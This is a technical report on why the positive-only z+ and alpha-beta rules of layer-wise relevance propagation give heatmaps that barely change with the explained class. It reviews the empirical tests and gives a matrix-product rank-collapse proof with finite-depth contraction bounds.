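# Class insensitivity and rank collapse in positive-relevance propagation (the z+ and alpha-beta rules of LRP)

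## How relevance propagation assigns a prediction to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual decisions of a neural network. It takes one output, such as the score for "cat" on a particular photograph, and passes it backward through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, which became popular with people who use image classifiers in medicine and the sciences. The user has to choose one of a family of rules for how a neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed it. Several of the best-known rules pass back only the contributions that raised a neuron's activation. The resulting pictures are easy to read, but because of the arithmetic of the backward pass, they hardly change when the user asks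 about a different class.

### The classifier and the question

An image classifier consists of layers of neurons. A neuron $j$ receives the activations $a_i$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the results together with a bias $b_j$, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

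The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. ReLU outputs are never negative, so above the pixel layer a contribution has the same sign as its weight. Convolutional layers fit the same description, with most weights equal to zero. The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its values are the raw class scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

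Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims to divide the logit that a network computed for one class among the input pixels. Each pixel $p$ receives a relevance $R_p$, and the relevances should add up to the logit. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The heatmap is an image of these relevances, summed over the three color channels. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes LRP from sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient to show which pixels would change the logit if someone altered them. On a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis also marks the empty street, because painting a motorbike there would raise the logit.

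A user can request a heatmap for any class, not only the one the network ranks first. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the network outputs a logit for each animal, and the user can choose either one to explain.

### The backward step

The pass begins with a starting signal, a vector of relevance on the output neurons. In standard LRP the neuron of the class in question gets its own logit and every other output neuron gets zero. From there the same step repeats, layer by layer. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, put it compactly: neuron $j$ sends each of its inputs $i$ a message, and each input adds up the messages that arrive,

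$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = v_{ij} R_j, \qquad \sum_i v_{ij} = 1, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The shares $v_{ij}$ of each neuron sum to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the logit from which the pass started. This property is called conservation.

We learn very little about the image from conservation alone. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a method could assign the entire score to the first pixel, or spread it evenly over the image, and still conserve it. The information has to come from each pixel's share of the score, which the rules set in different ways.

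The z-rule takes the contributions as they are, signs included:

$$v_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}.$$

Bach and colleagues keep the bias in the denominator, so it absorbs or adds some relevance. They also note that when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares can grow without bound. LRP-epsilon stabilizes the rule by moving the denominator away from zero by a small constant $\epsilon$, which also absorbs a little relevance.

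The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by giving each sign its own denominator. With $z^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z^-$ for the negative part,

$$v_{ij} = \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} \; - \; \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0.$$

Both fractions are non-negative, so $\beta$ alone controls how much negative relevance the rule introduces. The 2015 paper has a plus sign before $\beta$ and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which differs from the later convention only in the sign of $\beta$. In names such as LRP-alpha2-beta1, the numbers are the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

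Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the second term and leaves the z+ rule:

$$v_{ij} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}.$$

If a neuron has relevance 3, no bias, and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −1, the z-rule returns those contributions unchanged because they sum to 3. The z+ rule uses only the positive contributions, so it gives the first input three quarters of the relevance (2.25) and the second one quarter (0.75). The alpha2-beta1 rule doubles those amounts to 4.5 and 1.5 and assigns −3 to the only negative input.

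| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| z+ rule | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |

If the third input contributes −3.9 instead of −1 and the neuron's relevance stays at 3, the contributions sum to 0.1 and the z-rule gives 90, 30 and −117. The other two rows don't change. This is the stability people wanted from the z+ rule, but it also means that, under that rule, the size of a negative contribution doesn't affect how a neuron divides its relevance. Inhibition still matters indirectly, because it lowers the neuron's activation and therefore the relevance it receives from the layer above.

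### One rule, several names

The z+ rule has been introduced at least three times. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived it from a model of visual attention in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). In this model, a "winner" neuron in one layer picks a winner among its inputs, with probability proportional to activation times weight if the weight is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's relevance is its overall chance of winning. Samek and colleagues observed that this is the same as both the z+ rule and LRP-alpha1-beta0 when activations are non-negative. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which reformulates these rules as a two-player game, also treats the three as one rule.

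Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced by Montavon and colleagues, provides a derivation of the z+ rule. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs, looks for a nearby input where that function is zero, and assigns each input its share of the difference. For layers fed by ReLU outputs, the search scales down all positively contributing inputs by the same proportion until the neuron's output is zero. In the example, the inputs that contribute 3 and 1 must lose three quarters of their activation. Their contributions fall to 0.75 and 0.25, which the −1 cancels. The reductions, 2.25 and 0.75, are the values in the z+ row of the table.

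The argument needs two assumptions. Biases must be zero or negative, so that a silent point exists, and the relevance of each neuron must be roughly its activation times a positive constant. The second holds only approximately in a deep network. Pixels need separate treatment because their values can be negative after preprocessing. For them Montavon and colleagues derive another rule from the smallest and largest admissible pixel values, $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$, with $w_{ij}^-$ for the negative part of the weight:

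$$v_{ij} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}.$$

Its shares are non-negative too. Zhang and colleagues simply stop the pass before it reaches the pixels.

### A layer as a matrix

Number the layers from 0 (the pixels) to $n$ (the logits), and collect the relevances of layer $l$ in a vector $r_l$. The shares of a layer fit into a transition matrix $Z_l$, with a row for each receiving neuron $i$ in layer $l-1$ and a column for each sending neuron $j$ in layer $l$. The backward step becomes a matrix multiplication:

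$$r_{l-1} = Z_l \, r_l, \qquad (Z_l)_{ij} = v_{ij}.$$

The neuron in the example gives one column of such a matrix, which is $(1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ under the z-rule, $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$ under the z+ rule and $(1.5, 0.5, -1)$ under alpha2-beta1. Let $Z_l^+$ be the matrix of the z+ rule. It has no negative entries and, ignoring biases, each column sums to 1, so each column is a probability distribution over the neurons below. If an implementation includes a positive bias in the denominator, the column sums to slightly less than 1. The alpha-beta rule combines two matrices of this kind, $Z_l = \alpha Z_l^+ - \beta Z_l^-$, where $Z_l^-$ holds the shares among negative contributions.

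ReLU and max-pooling layers follow the same pattern. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, and a neuron with zero activation receives none because it contributes nothing to the layer above. For max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in a small patch, Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with that activation, so the column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Sharing the relevance in proportion to activation also gives non-negative columns that sum to 1.

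Software never stores these matrices. For the z+ rule it runs the layer forward with the negative weights set to zero, divides the incoming relevance by the result, sends the quotient back through the same positive weights, and multiplies by the activations. The matrix form is useful because it shows the whole pass in one line:

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, r_n, \qquad r_n = f_k(x)\, e_k .$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for the image $x$, and $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 at position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) analyzes the rules in this form. Zhang and colleagues write the same product with row vectors, so the rows of their matrices sum to 1.

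The entries of every $Z_l$ depend on the weights and on the activations from the forward pass, so the choice of class enters only through $r_n$. If $C$ is the product of the matrices, the heatmap for class $k$ is column $k$ of $C$ scaled by that class's logit. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the columns of $C$ therefore give all 1,000 possible heatmaps of an image, up to scaling.

### Why people chose positive-only rules

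Applying the z-rule to a whole network usually gives a noisy map, as *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes, with positive and negative specks next to each other. Positive-only rules give smooth maps in which each pixel's relevance is zero or positive. These maps also change gradually as the image does, which gradient-based maps often fail to do. For these reasons, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on LRP and related techniques, recommends the Deep Taylor rules as the default. It reports that LRP-alpha1-beta0 was more stable on GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, while alpha2-beta1 worked well on the shallower CaffeNet. It advises switching to alpha2-beta1 when maps are too diffuse or the user needs negative relevance. LRP-alpha1-beta0 was probably also popular because it has no free parameter to tune, an advantage that *A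 Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) mentions. Sixt and colleagues cite a study that used the rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that positivity assumes no pixel counts against the class. This is a strong assumption for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where one would expect the dog's pixels to count against "cat".

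Class sensitivity, the property that the heatmap changes when a different class is explained, is therefore hard to achieve with the z+ rule. The weights that distinguish "cat" from "dog" at the output appear only in two columns of $Z_n^+$. Those columns spread the two logits over the last hidden layer, and the resulting patterns differ to the extent that the two classes draw on different hidden neurons. All the matrices below $Z_n^+$ are the same for both classes. Viewers normalize heatmaps before looking at them, which removes any difference in overall scale, so the patterns themselves must remain different through $n-1$ further multiplications by non-negative matrices. How different they remain depends on how quickly the product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which sends every starting signal to the same pattern.

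## Heatmaps that stay the same when the explained class changes

The simplest way to check class sensitivity is to explain two classes for the same photograph and compare the heatmaps. Several groups did this between 2016 and 2020 and found that the heatmaps barely changed under the z+ rule.

### Swapping the class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared heatmaps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They applied the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where they used the pixel rule from Deep Taylor decomposition. For each photograph they drew four heatmaps, three of which explained the network's three highest-ranked classes. The fourth started from ten classes at once, which they picked at random from the network's top 100 so that the starting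 logits would be positive. On each network the four maps were almost identical, though VGG-16 gave crisper maps than GoogLeNet.

They also ran VGG-16 on photographs that show zebras and elephants together. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and each marked both animals. On a photograph of a toy shop, Gu and colleagues explained eight active neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and got nearly the same heatmap for each.

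These were all judgments by eye on a handful of images, but Sixt and colleagues measured the difference for one photograph. They computed VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel", rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. The L1-norm of the result (the sum of absolute differences) was 0.000371. Even if that figure is an average per pixel, it is less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step on an 8-bit screen (1/255, or about 0.004).

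A viewer can also miss a real difference between maps. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, compared maps for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" on a photograph that contains both animals. The alpha-beta rule marked the same areas for both classes, as expected. They also found the z-rule maps hard to tell apart. Measurements show that the z-rule does respond to the class, but its maps are so noisy that a viewer can't easily see the change.

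### The random-logit test

Sixt and colleagues therefore turned the swap into a measurement, the random-logit test. For each image they computed one heatmap for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, and scored how alike the two were with the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two images window by window. For a window $u$ in one image and the window $v$ at the same place in the other,

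$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The left-hand factor in the numerator, together with its counterpart below, compares brightness, and the remaining factors compare contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

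On 200 ImageNet validation images, the z+ rule and the other methods that suffer from rank collapse had an SSIM very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The split was the same on ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The methods with an SSIM near 1 also included some from outside LRP, such as Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient backward.

The gap is wide enough that the exact threshold doesn't matter. Scores below 1 are harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the map for the true class should differ from the map for a random one, so 0.8 isn't necessarily worse than 0.4. The test can expose an insensitive method, but a low score doesn't show that a map is right, since a method that generated new random noise for every class would score close to zero.

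The sign of the logit also affects the test. A randomly chosen class often has a negative logit, and the z+ rule then produces the usual pattern with its sign reversed. In the common color scheme, a red map turns blue, and a naive similarity score indicates a large change even though the pattern is the same. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the network's weights, they handled this flip by also scoring the inverted map and keeping the higher value. Gu and colleagues avoided it by choosing only among high-ranking classes.

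The random-logit test is now easy to run, because Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes it as a ready-made metric.

### Who noticed, and why most users did not

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Excitation Backprop, showed that its GoogLeNet map for "elephant" failed to suppress the zebra beside it, and they offered a contrastive version of the method as a remedy. Sixt and colleagues also credit a 2017 workshop paper by Rieger, *Separable Explanations of Neural Network Decisions*, with identifying the problem. Gu and colleagues followed in 2018 with the first broad demonstration on standard networks. In 2019 Kohlbrenner and colleagues wrote that the alpha-beta rule tends to give relevance to the same features whichever class the user picks. Three of them had helped write the original LRP paper: Alexander Binder, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin,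 who was its first author under the name Sebastian Bach.

Most of this work tried to make the maps more sensitive to the class. According to Sixt and colleagues, none of it identified the correct cause of the insensitivity. Gu and colleagues attributed it to the pattern of active ReLU and pooling units, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation and attribute it to rank collapse.

Sixt and colleagues also discuss why so few users had noticed the problem. The first reason they give is the lack of ground truth. Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used, so it's easy to blame the network for an odd heatmap. They also note that the usual benchmarks (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) have a single object class in each image. A user who explains only the predicted class sees the object highlighted and has no reason to look further.

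A class-insensitive map can do very well on images with one dominant object when the task is only to find that object. Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the bright parts of various heatmaps and compared them with hand-drawn boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet images. The error rate was 38.7% for the plain Excitation Backprop (z+) map, 41.6% for gradient maps, and 57.8% for LRP, which they ran with its original software.

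Kohlbrenner and colleagues made a similar measurement on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. For every labeled object class in an image, they computed the share of positive relevance inside that class's bounding boxes. PASCAL VOC images often contain several classes, while the ImageNet images show one each.

| Map | PASCAL VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance spread evenly | 32.2% | 54.7% |
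| z+ rule | 40.3% | 69.9% |
| z-rule | 48.0% | 63.2% |

The z+ rule does better than the z-rule on ImageNet but worse on PASCAL VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weak PASCAL VOC result to its tendency to mark every object in the image. The comparison between datasets isn't clean, because each was tested with a different network. The ImageNet network, VGG-16, is deeper, and they attribute the z-rule's poor score there to that depth. Still, someone who had tested only on ImageNet would have concluded that the z+ rule was better.

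The Pointing Game of Zhang and colleagues was built to reward class sensitivity, but its scores can still understate class insensitivity. A method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on an object of the requested class. On PASCAL VOC, pointing at the center of every image scores 69.5%. On a harder subset, where the target is small and at least one other class is present, the center scores 42.6% and plain Excitation Backprop on GoogLeNet scores 60.4%. Excitation Backprop had two advantages in this test that an ordinary heatmap, which runs from a single logit to the pixels, lacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier at many positions across the image and started each backward pass from the resulting grid of scores for the requested class, so the starting signal already contained a rough location for the object. They also stopped the pass at an intermediate layer, which left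 fewer matrices to multiply.

### Could identical maps be correct?

A defender of the z+ rule can reply that the network may use the same pixels for both classes. If it does, the identical heatmaps are accurate, and the user was wrong to expect them to differ.

When an image contains a single object, maps for different classes can reasonably look alike. In a photograph of a Persian cat, the fur and the face presumably raise the logit for "Siamese cat" as well. Even a map for an absurd class such as "barbell" will probably highlight the cat, because conservation requires the relevance to be assigned somewhere and most of the strongly active neurons respond to the cat. Gu and colleagues concede that even their contrastive maps look similar for similar classes. So when maps for two classes cover the same object in an ImageNet photograph, we can't conclude that either map is wrong. Shared evidence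 accounts less well for an SSIM of almost exactly 1, since that requires every part of the cat to matter in the same proportion for "Siamese cat" and for a randomly chosen class.

Images with two objects provide a much better test of whether the maps are correct. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show a photograph for which VGG-16 gives "zebra" a logit of 16.87 and "African elephant" a logit of 16.28. Suppose the heatmaps for both classes put 40% of the relevance on the zebra and 60% on the elephant. Relevance is supposed to be a share of the logit, so covering the zebra should lower both logits by roughly 40%, to about 10.1 and 9.8. "Zebra" would still have the higher logit with no zebra visible. This estimate is rough, since a deep network doesn't respond to a covered region in exact proportion to its relevance. But if the maps are correct and proportional to each other, covering either animal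 shouldn't change which class ranks higher, and a classifier that behaved this way could hardly distinguish the two animals.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced either the object of a given class or everything around it with average colors and measured the change in that class's logit. On both datasets they tested, replacing the object lowered the logit more than replacing the surroundings, most clearly for small objects. In PASCAL VOC the surroundings often include objects of other classes, so the result suggests that the evidence for different classes is in different parts of the image. They ran this experiment to justify their bounding-box score and report only averages, so it doesn't show where the evidence is in any single photograph.

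The toy-shop experiment supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues' contrastive variant produced different maps for the eight neurons, showing that one responded mainly to a toy lion, another to a gorilla and another to a panda. Covering the patch that the variant had found for a neuron sharply reduced that neuron's activation. The neurons therefore depended on different parts of the image, which the plain z+ maps had failed to show.

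One could also defend the objection by pointing out that networks learn from context. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relies on the faucet when the target is the sink, because the two usually appear together. Zebras and elephants share a habitat, so a zebra might add a little to the "elephant" score. This would explain some overlap between the maps, but not why they coincide. For that, the zebra's contribution relative to the elephant's would have to be exactly the same for both class scores.

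### Class-insensitive maps outside LRP

Other popular explanation methods show the same insensitivity to class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) studies class activation mapping (CAM) methods, which don't send relevance all the way to the pixels. A CAM method takes the activation maps of one late convolutional layer, weights each by its importance for the chosen class, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The best-known CAM method, Grad-CAM, takes the weights from the gradient.

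For each image, Williamson and colleagues compared the heatmaps for the network's two highest-scoring classes. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much the two selections overlapped. Random selections of that size would overlap by about 5%. They set a far more lenient threshold of 50%, and a method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that its median overlap was below that. They tested five existing CAM methods on ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large, using up to 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network.

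Half of the twenty combinations failed. Grad-CAM failed on every network except DenseNet. All five methods passed on DenseNet when the activations came from the last convolutional layer, but four failed when they came from the final normalization layer. Williamson and colleagues link this difference to sparsity. On average, fewer than 20 channels per class are active in the convolutional layer, while nearly all channels are active in the normalization layer.

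Rank collapse can't be the reason here, because these methods don't multiply a long chain of non-negative matrices. Part of the overlap probably comes from the maps being coarse. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, so 5% of the image is about two and a half of them, and two maps that peak at the same position will overlap heavily. The shared-evidence objection also applies in full. ImageNet photographs have one labeled object, the top two classes are often closely related, and Williamson and colleagues didn't score related and unrelated pairs separately. Their result shows that a user can't count on CAM maps to separate the two leading classes, but it is weaker evidence that those maps are wrong than the zebra and elephant example is for z+ maps. They didn't test the z+ rule.

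### What a user loses

A class-insensitive map still shows where the network found strong features, which is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show why the network chose one class over another. An engineer trying to understand a mistake would naturally compare the map for the wrong class with the map for the right one, but under the z+ rule the two maps look the same. The map for the wrong class may even look convincing because it highlights the object. Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a 2021 study of human users in which visual explanations raised people's trust in a model even when it was wrong.

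This could matter most in medical imaging. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions in MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Böhle and colleagues, 2019) relied on LRP-alpha1-beta0. Sixt and colleagues are not very concerned about this, arguing that local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and that the scans contain no conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain. If so, such a scan resembles a photograph with one object, and a heatmap that depends mostly on the early layers can still highlight the right tissue.

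That defense holds if the question is which tissue the network responds to. But a doctor with a doubtful case is more likely to ask which regions are evidence for the disease and which are evidence against it. If the map is insensitive to the class, the heatmaps for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" show the same pattern, so she can't use them to tell. A patient whom the network wrongly classified as healthy would get much the same heatmap as if it had made the correct diagnosis. Sixt and colleagues didn't test the network that Böhle and colleagues used, so its insensitivity is an inference from the rule and from how other networks behave. Checking it would take one extra backward pass per scan, starting from the other class.

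## Why products of non-negative matrices lose the class

Under the z+ rule, a layer's relevance vector is, up to scale, an average of the columns of a transition matrix, weighted by the relevances in the layer above. Changing the class changes the weights but not the columns. Two averages of the same columns can't be further apart than the two most distant columns, and they are usually much closer. A pass through VGG-16 averages this way 16 times, and most of these steps remove part of the difference between the classes.

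Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the difference vanishes in the limit of infinitely many such steps. An older bound from the theory of Markov chains applies to networks of ordinary depth and also gives a rate at which the difference shrinks.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ whose sizes stay below some bound and allow multiplication. It assumes that the matrices approach a limit, entry by entry, and that this limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The product then converges to a rank-1 matrix:

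$$\bar{C} = \prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar{c}\,\gamma^{\top}.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Multiplying $\bar{C}$ by a starting signal $v$ gives $\bar{c}\,(\gamma^{\top} v)$, so the starting signal affects only the number $\gamma^{\top} v$ that scales $\bar{c}$.

For the z+ rule, the number that scales the heatmap for each class is the logit. Each column of $Z_l^+$ sums to 1, so each column of a product of such matrices also sums to 1. After complete collapse, all the columns of the product would be multiples of $\bar{c}$ with the same sum, so they would be identical. The heatmap for class $k$ would therefore be $f_k(x)\,\bar{c}$, with $\bar{c}$ scaled to sum to 1, and the logit would set only the heatmap's brightness and sign.

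In the theorem, $A_1$ corresponds to the layer next to the pixels, and each later matrix corresponds to a layer closer to the output. So the theorem describes a network whose lower layers stay fixed while more layers are added on top. The lower layers largely determine $\bar{c}$, which fits the observation by Sixt and colleagues that the affected methods tend to highlight low-level features.

The proof can be pictured by drawing the columns of $A_1$ as arrows from the origin. They have no negative entries, so in two dimensions they all lie in the upper right quadrant. Their non-negative combinations fill a cone, which in two dimensions is the wedge between the two outermost arrows. Each column of $A_1 A_2$ is such a combination, so it lies inside the wedge. The columns of $A_1 A_2 A_3$ lie inside the narrower wedge of $A_1 A_2$, and so on. Under the theorem's conditions, the wedge keeps narrowing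 until only one direction is left. The argument doesn't cover rules with negative relevance because a negative entry can carry a column out of the wedge.

Orthogonal columns are excluded because multiplying by a matrix that has them can leave the wedge as wide as before. Two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if they have no positive entry in the same place. The columns of the identity matrix are an example, and multiplying by the identity doesn't narrow the wedge.

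### The steps of the proof

Let $M_n = A_1 \cdots A_n$, and let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of $M_n$. This is the cosine of the widest angle in the wedge formed by the columns, so $M_n$ approaches rank 1 as $s_n$ approaches 1.

Sixt and colleagues first show that $s_n$ never falls. Let $v_i$ be the columns of $M_n$, rescaled to length 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the columns of $A_{n+1}$ that produce the widest angle in $M_{n+1}$. Then

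$$s_{n+1} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i\rVert \, \lVert \sum_j b_j v_j\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{(\sum_i a_i)(\sum_j b_j)} \;\ge\; s_n .$$

The first inequality holds because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The second holds because every pair of columns has a cosine similarity of at least $s_n$. A sequence that never decreases and can't exceed 1 must converge.

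It remains to rule out a limit below 1. Sixt and colleagues assume such a limit and distinguish two cases. In one, some pair of columns stays more alike than the worst pair by at least a fixed factor. The second inequality then has slack, and $s_n$ grows by a constant factor every time a new matrix mixes that pair. This growth can't continue forever, so the entries of $A_n$ that do the mixing must go to zero. In the other case, all pairs settle at the same similarity below 1. The columns then point in different directions, so the sum of two columns is shorter than their lengths added together, and the first inequality has slack. Again the entries that do the adding must go to zero. This leaves a short list of possible limit matrices, and the theorem excludes nearly all of them.

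The last lines of the proof also list an exception that the theorem's statement doesn't exclude: limit matrices with a column that has only one non-zero entry. For example, the matrix with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ has no zero column, and its columns aren't orthogonal. But in its $n$-th power the first column is still $(1, 0)$ while the second is $(2^n - 1,\, 2^n)$, so the angle between them approaches 45 degrees. The second column roughly doubles in length at each step, so the first soon contributes almost nothing to the mixture, though rescaling the columns to length 1 hides this growth.

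Under the z+ rule, conservation makes every column sum to 1, so no column can outgrow another. The matrix with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a column with a single non-zero entry, but the columns of its $n$-th power, $(1, 0)$ and $(1 - 0.5^n,\, 0.5^n)$, still converge to the same vector as $n$ grows.

Sixt and colleagues credit the result for square matrices to Hajnal's *On Products of Non-negative Matrices* (1976) and Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006). Neural network layers differ in width, so their matrices are rarely square. Sixt and colleagues point out that one can group neighboring matrices so that each group's product is square, then apply Friedland's theorem to these products. Their proof avoids the algebraic geometry that Friedland's requires.

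### A bound for finite depth

The theorem describes a limit, but a real network has finitely many layers. The theorem also gives no rate at which the columns align, and non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee a fast one. *Almost Sure Convergence of Products of 2 × 2 Nonnegative Matrices* (2013) gives examples in which the columns align only at a rate of $1/n$. One is the matrix with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose $n$-th power has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(n, 1)$.

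Because relevance is conserved, each column of $Z_l^+$ is a probability distribution. The backward pass therefore describes a random walk from the neuron of the chosen class to a pixel, like the chain of winners in the model of Zhang and colleagues. The heatmap divided by the logit gives the probability of ending at each pixel. The heatmap is sensitive to the class to the extent that these probabilities depend on the starting neuron.

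The theory of Markov chains measures this with the contraction coefficient, also called the Dobrushin coefficient. For a layer with transition matrix $Z$, it is half the largest L1 distance between two columns:

$$\delta(Z) = \tfrac12 \max_{j, j'} \sum_i \left| Z_{ij} - Z_{ij'} \right| \;=\; 1 - \min_{j, j'} \sum_i \min\left(Z_{ij}, Z_{ij'}\right).$$

Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, list these and other equivalent forms. They allow rectangular matrices and write the distributions as rows, while this report writes them as columns. The second form is easier to interpret. For two neurons $j$ and $j'$, the sum on the right is the overlap of their distributions, the share of relevance that both send to the same inputs. The coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two neurons in the layer.

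Two relevance vectors with equal sums move closer together by at least this factor:

$$\lVert Z r - Z r' \rVert_1 \le \delta(Z)\, \lVert r - r' \rVert_1 .$$

The entries of the difference between the two vectors sum to zero, so the difference has a surplus of total size $m$ on some neurons and a deficit of the same size on others. Its L1-norm is $2m$. The layer turns the surplus into $m$ times a weighted average of the columns of $Z$, and the deficit into $m$ times another such average. These averages are at most $2\delta(Z)$ apart in L1-norm, so the norm of the new difference is at most $2\delta(Z)\,m$, which is $\delta(Z)$ times the old norm.

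Different classes usually have different logits, so the vectors must first be put on the same scale. If we divide each heatmap by its logit, the starting signals are $e_k$ and $e_{k'}$, with an L1 distance of 2. This is the largest distance two distributions can have. At the pixels,

$$\lVert r_0 - r_0' \rVert_1 \;\le\; 2 \prod_{l=1}^{n} \delta(Z_l).$$

The bound holds for any finite number of layers and limits the difference that remains after each one. The matrices may differ from layer to layer. The bound requires the columns to sum to 1, so it applies to implementations that leave biases out of the denominator.

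Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use the same matrix form of LRP and define a relevance-conserving rule by its column sums. To find how many maps one must average to get a stable result, they first used singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. For the z+ rule, this gave an upper bound of $\sqrt{R}$ for a layer with $R$ sending neurons, and the product of these bounds over many layers is huge. The collapse isn't visible in the Euclidean bound because the bound must also hold for wide layers that send all their relevance to a few inputs. In the L1-norm, no z+ layer can increase the distance between two vectors.

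The same holds for other measures of distance. Makur and Zheng describe the data processing inequality, which implies that passing two distributions through the same transition matrix can't increase their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well they can be told apart from samples. So the lower layers can't restore class information that the upper layers have removed.

### What a low coefficient means in a network

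The coefficient is below 1 exactly when no two columns are orthogonal. Makur and Zheng call such matrices "scrambling". In a network, this means that any two neurons in the layer share at least one active input that has positive weights to both.

If even one neuron in the lower layer receives a share of at least $\gamma$ from every neuron above it, then all pairs overlap by at least $\gamma$ and the coefficient is at most $1 - \gamma$. *Reaching Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2014) applies this fact to computers in a network that agree on a value by repeatedly averaging what they receive from one another. The mathematics is the same here, but agreement between the classes is unwanted.

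A dense layer connects every neuron to every input, and Sixt and colleagues state that its z+ matrix meets the conditions of their theorem. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 100 inputs are active and each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. An input contributes positively to both neurons of a pair with probability 1/4, so the probability that the pair shares no such input is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The signs of trained weights aren't random, but two neurons would need very specialized weights to have no positively contributing input in common.

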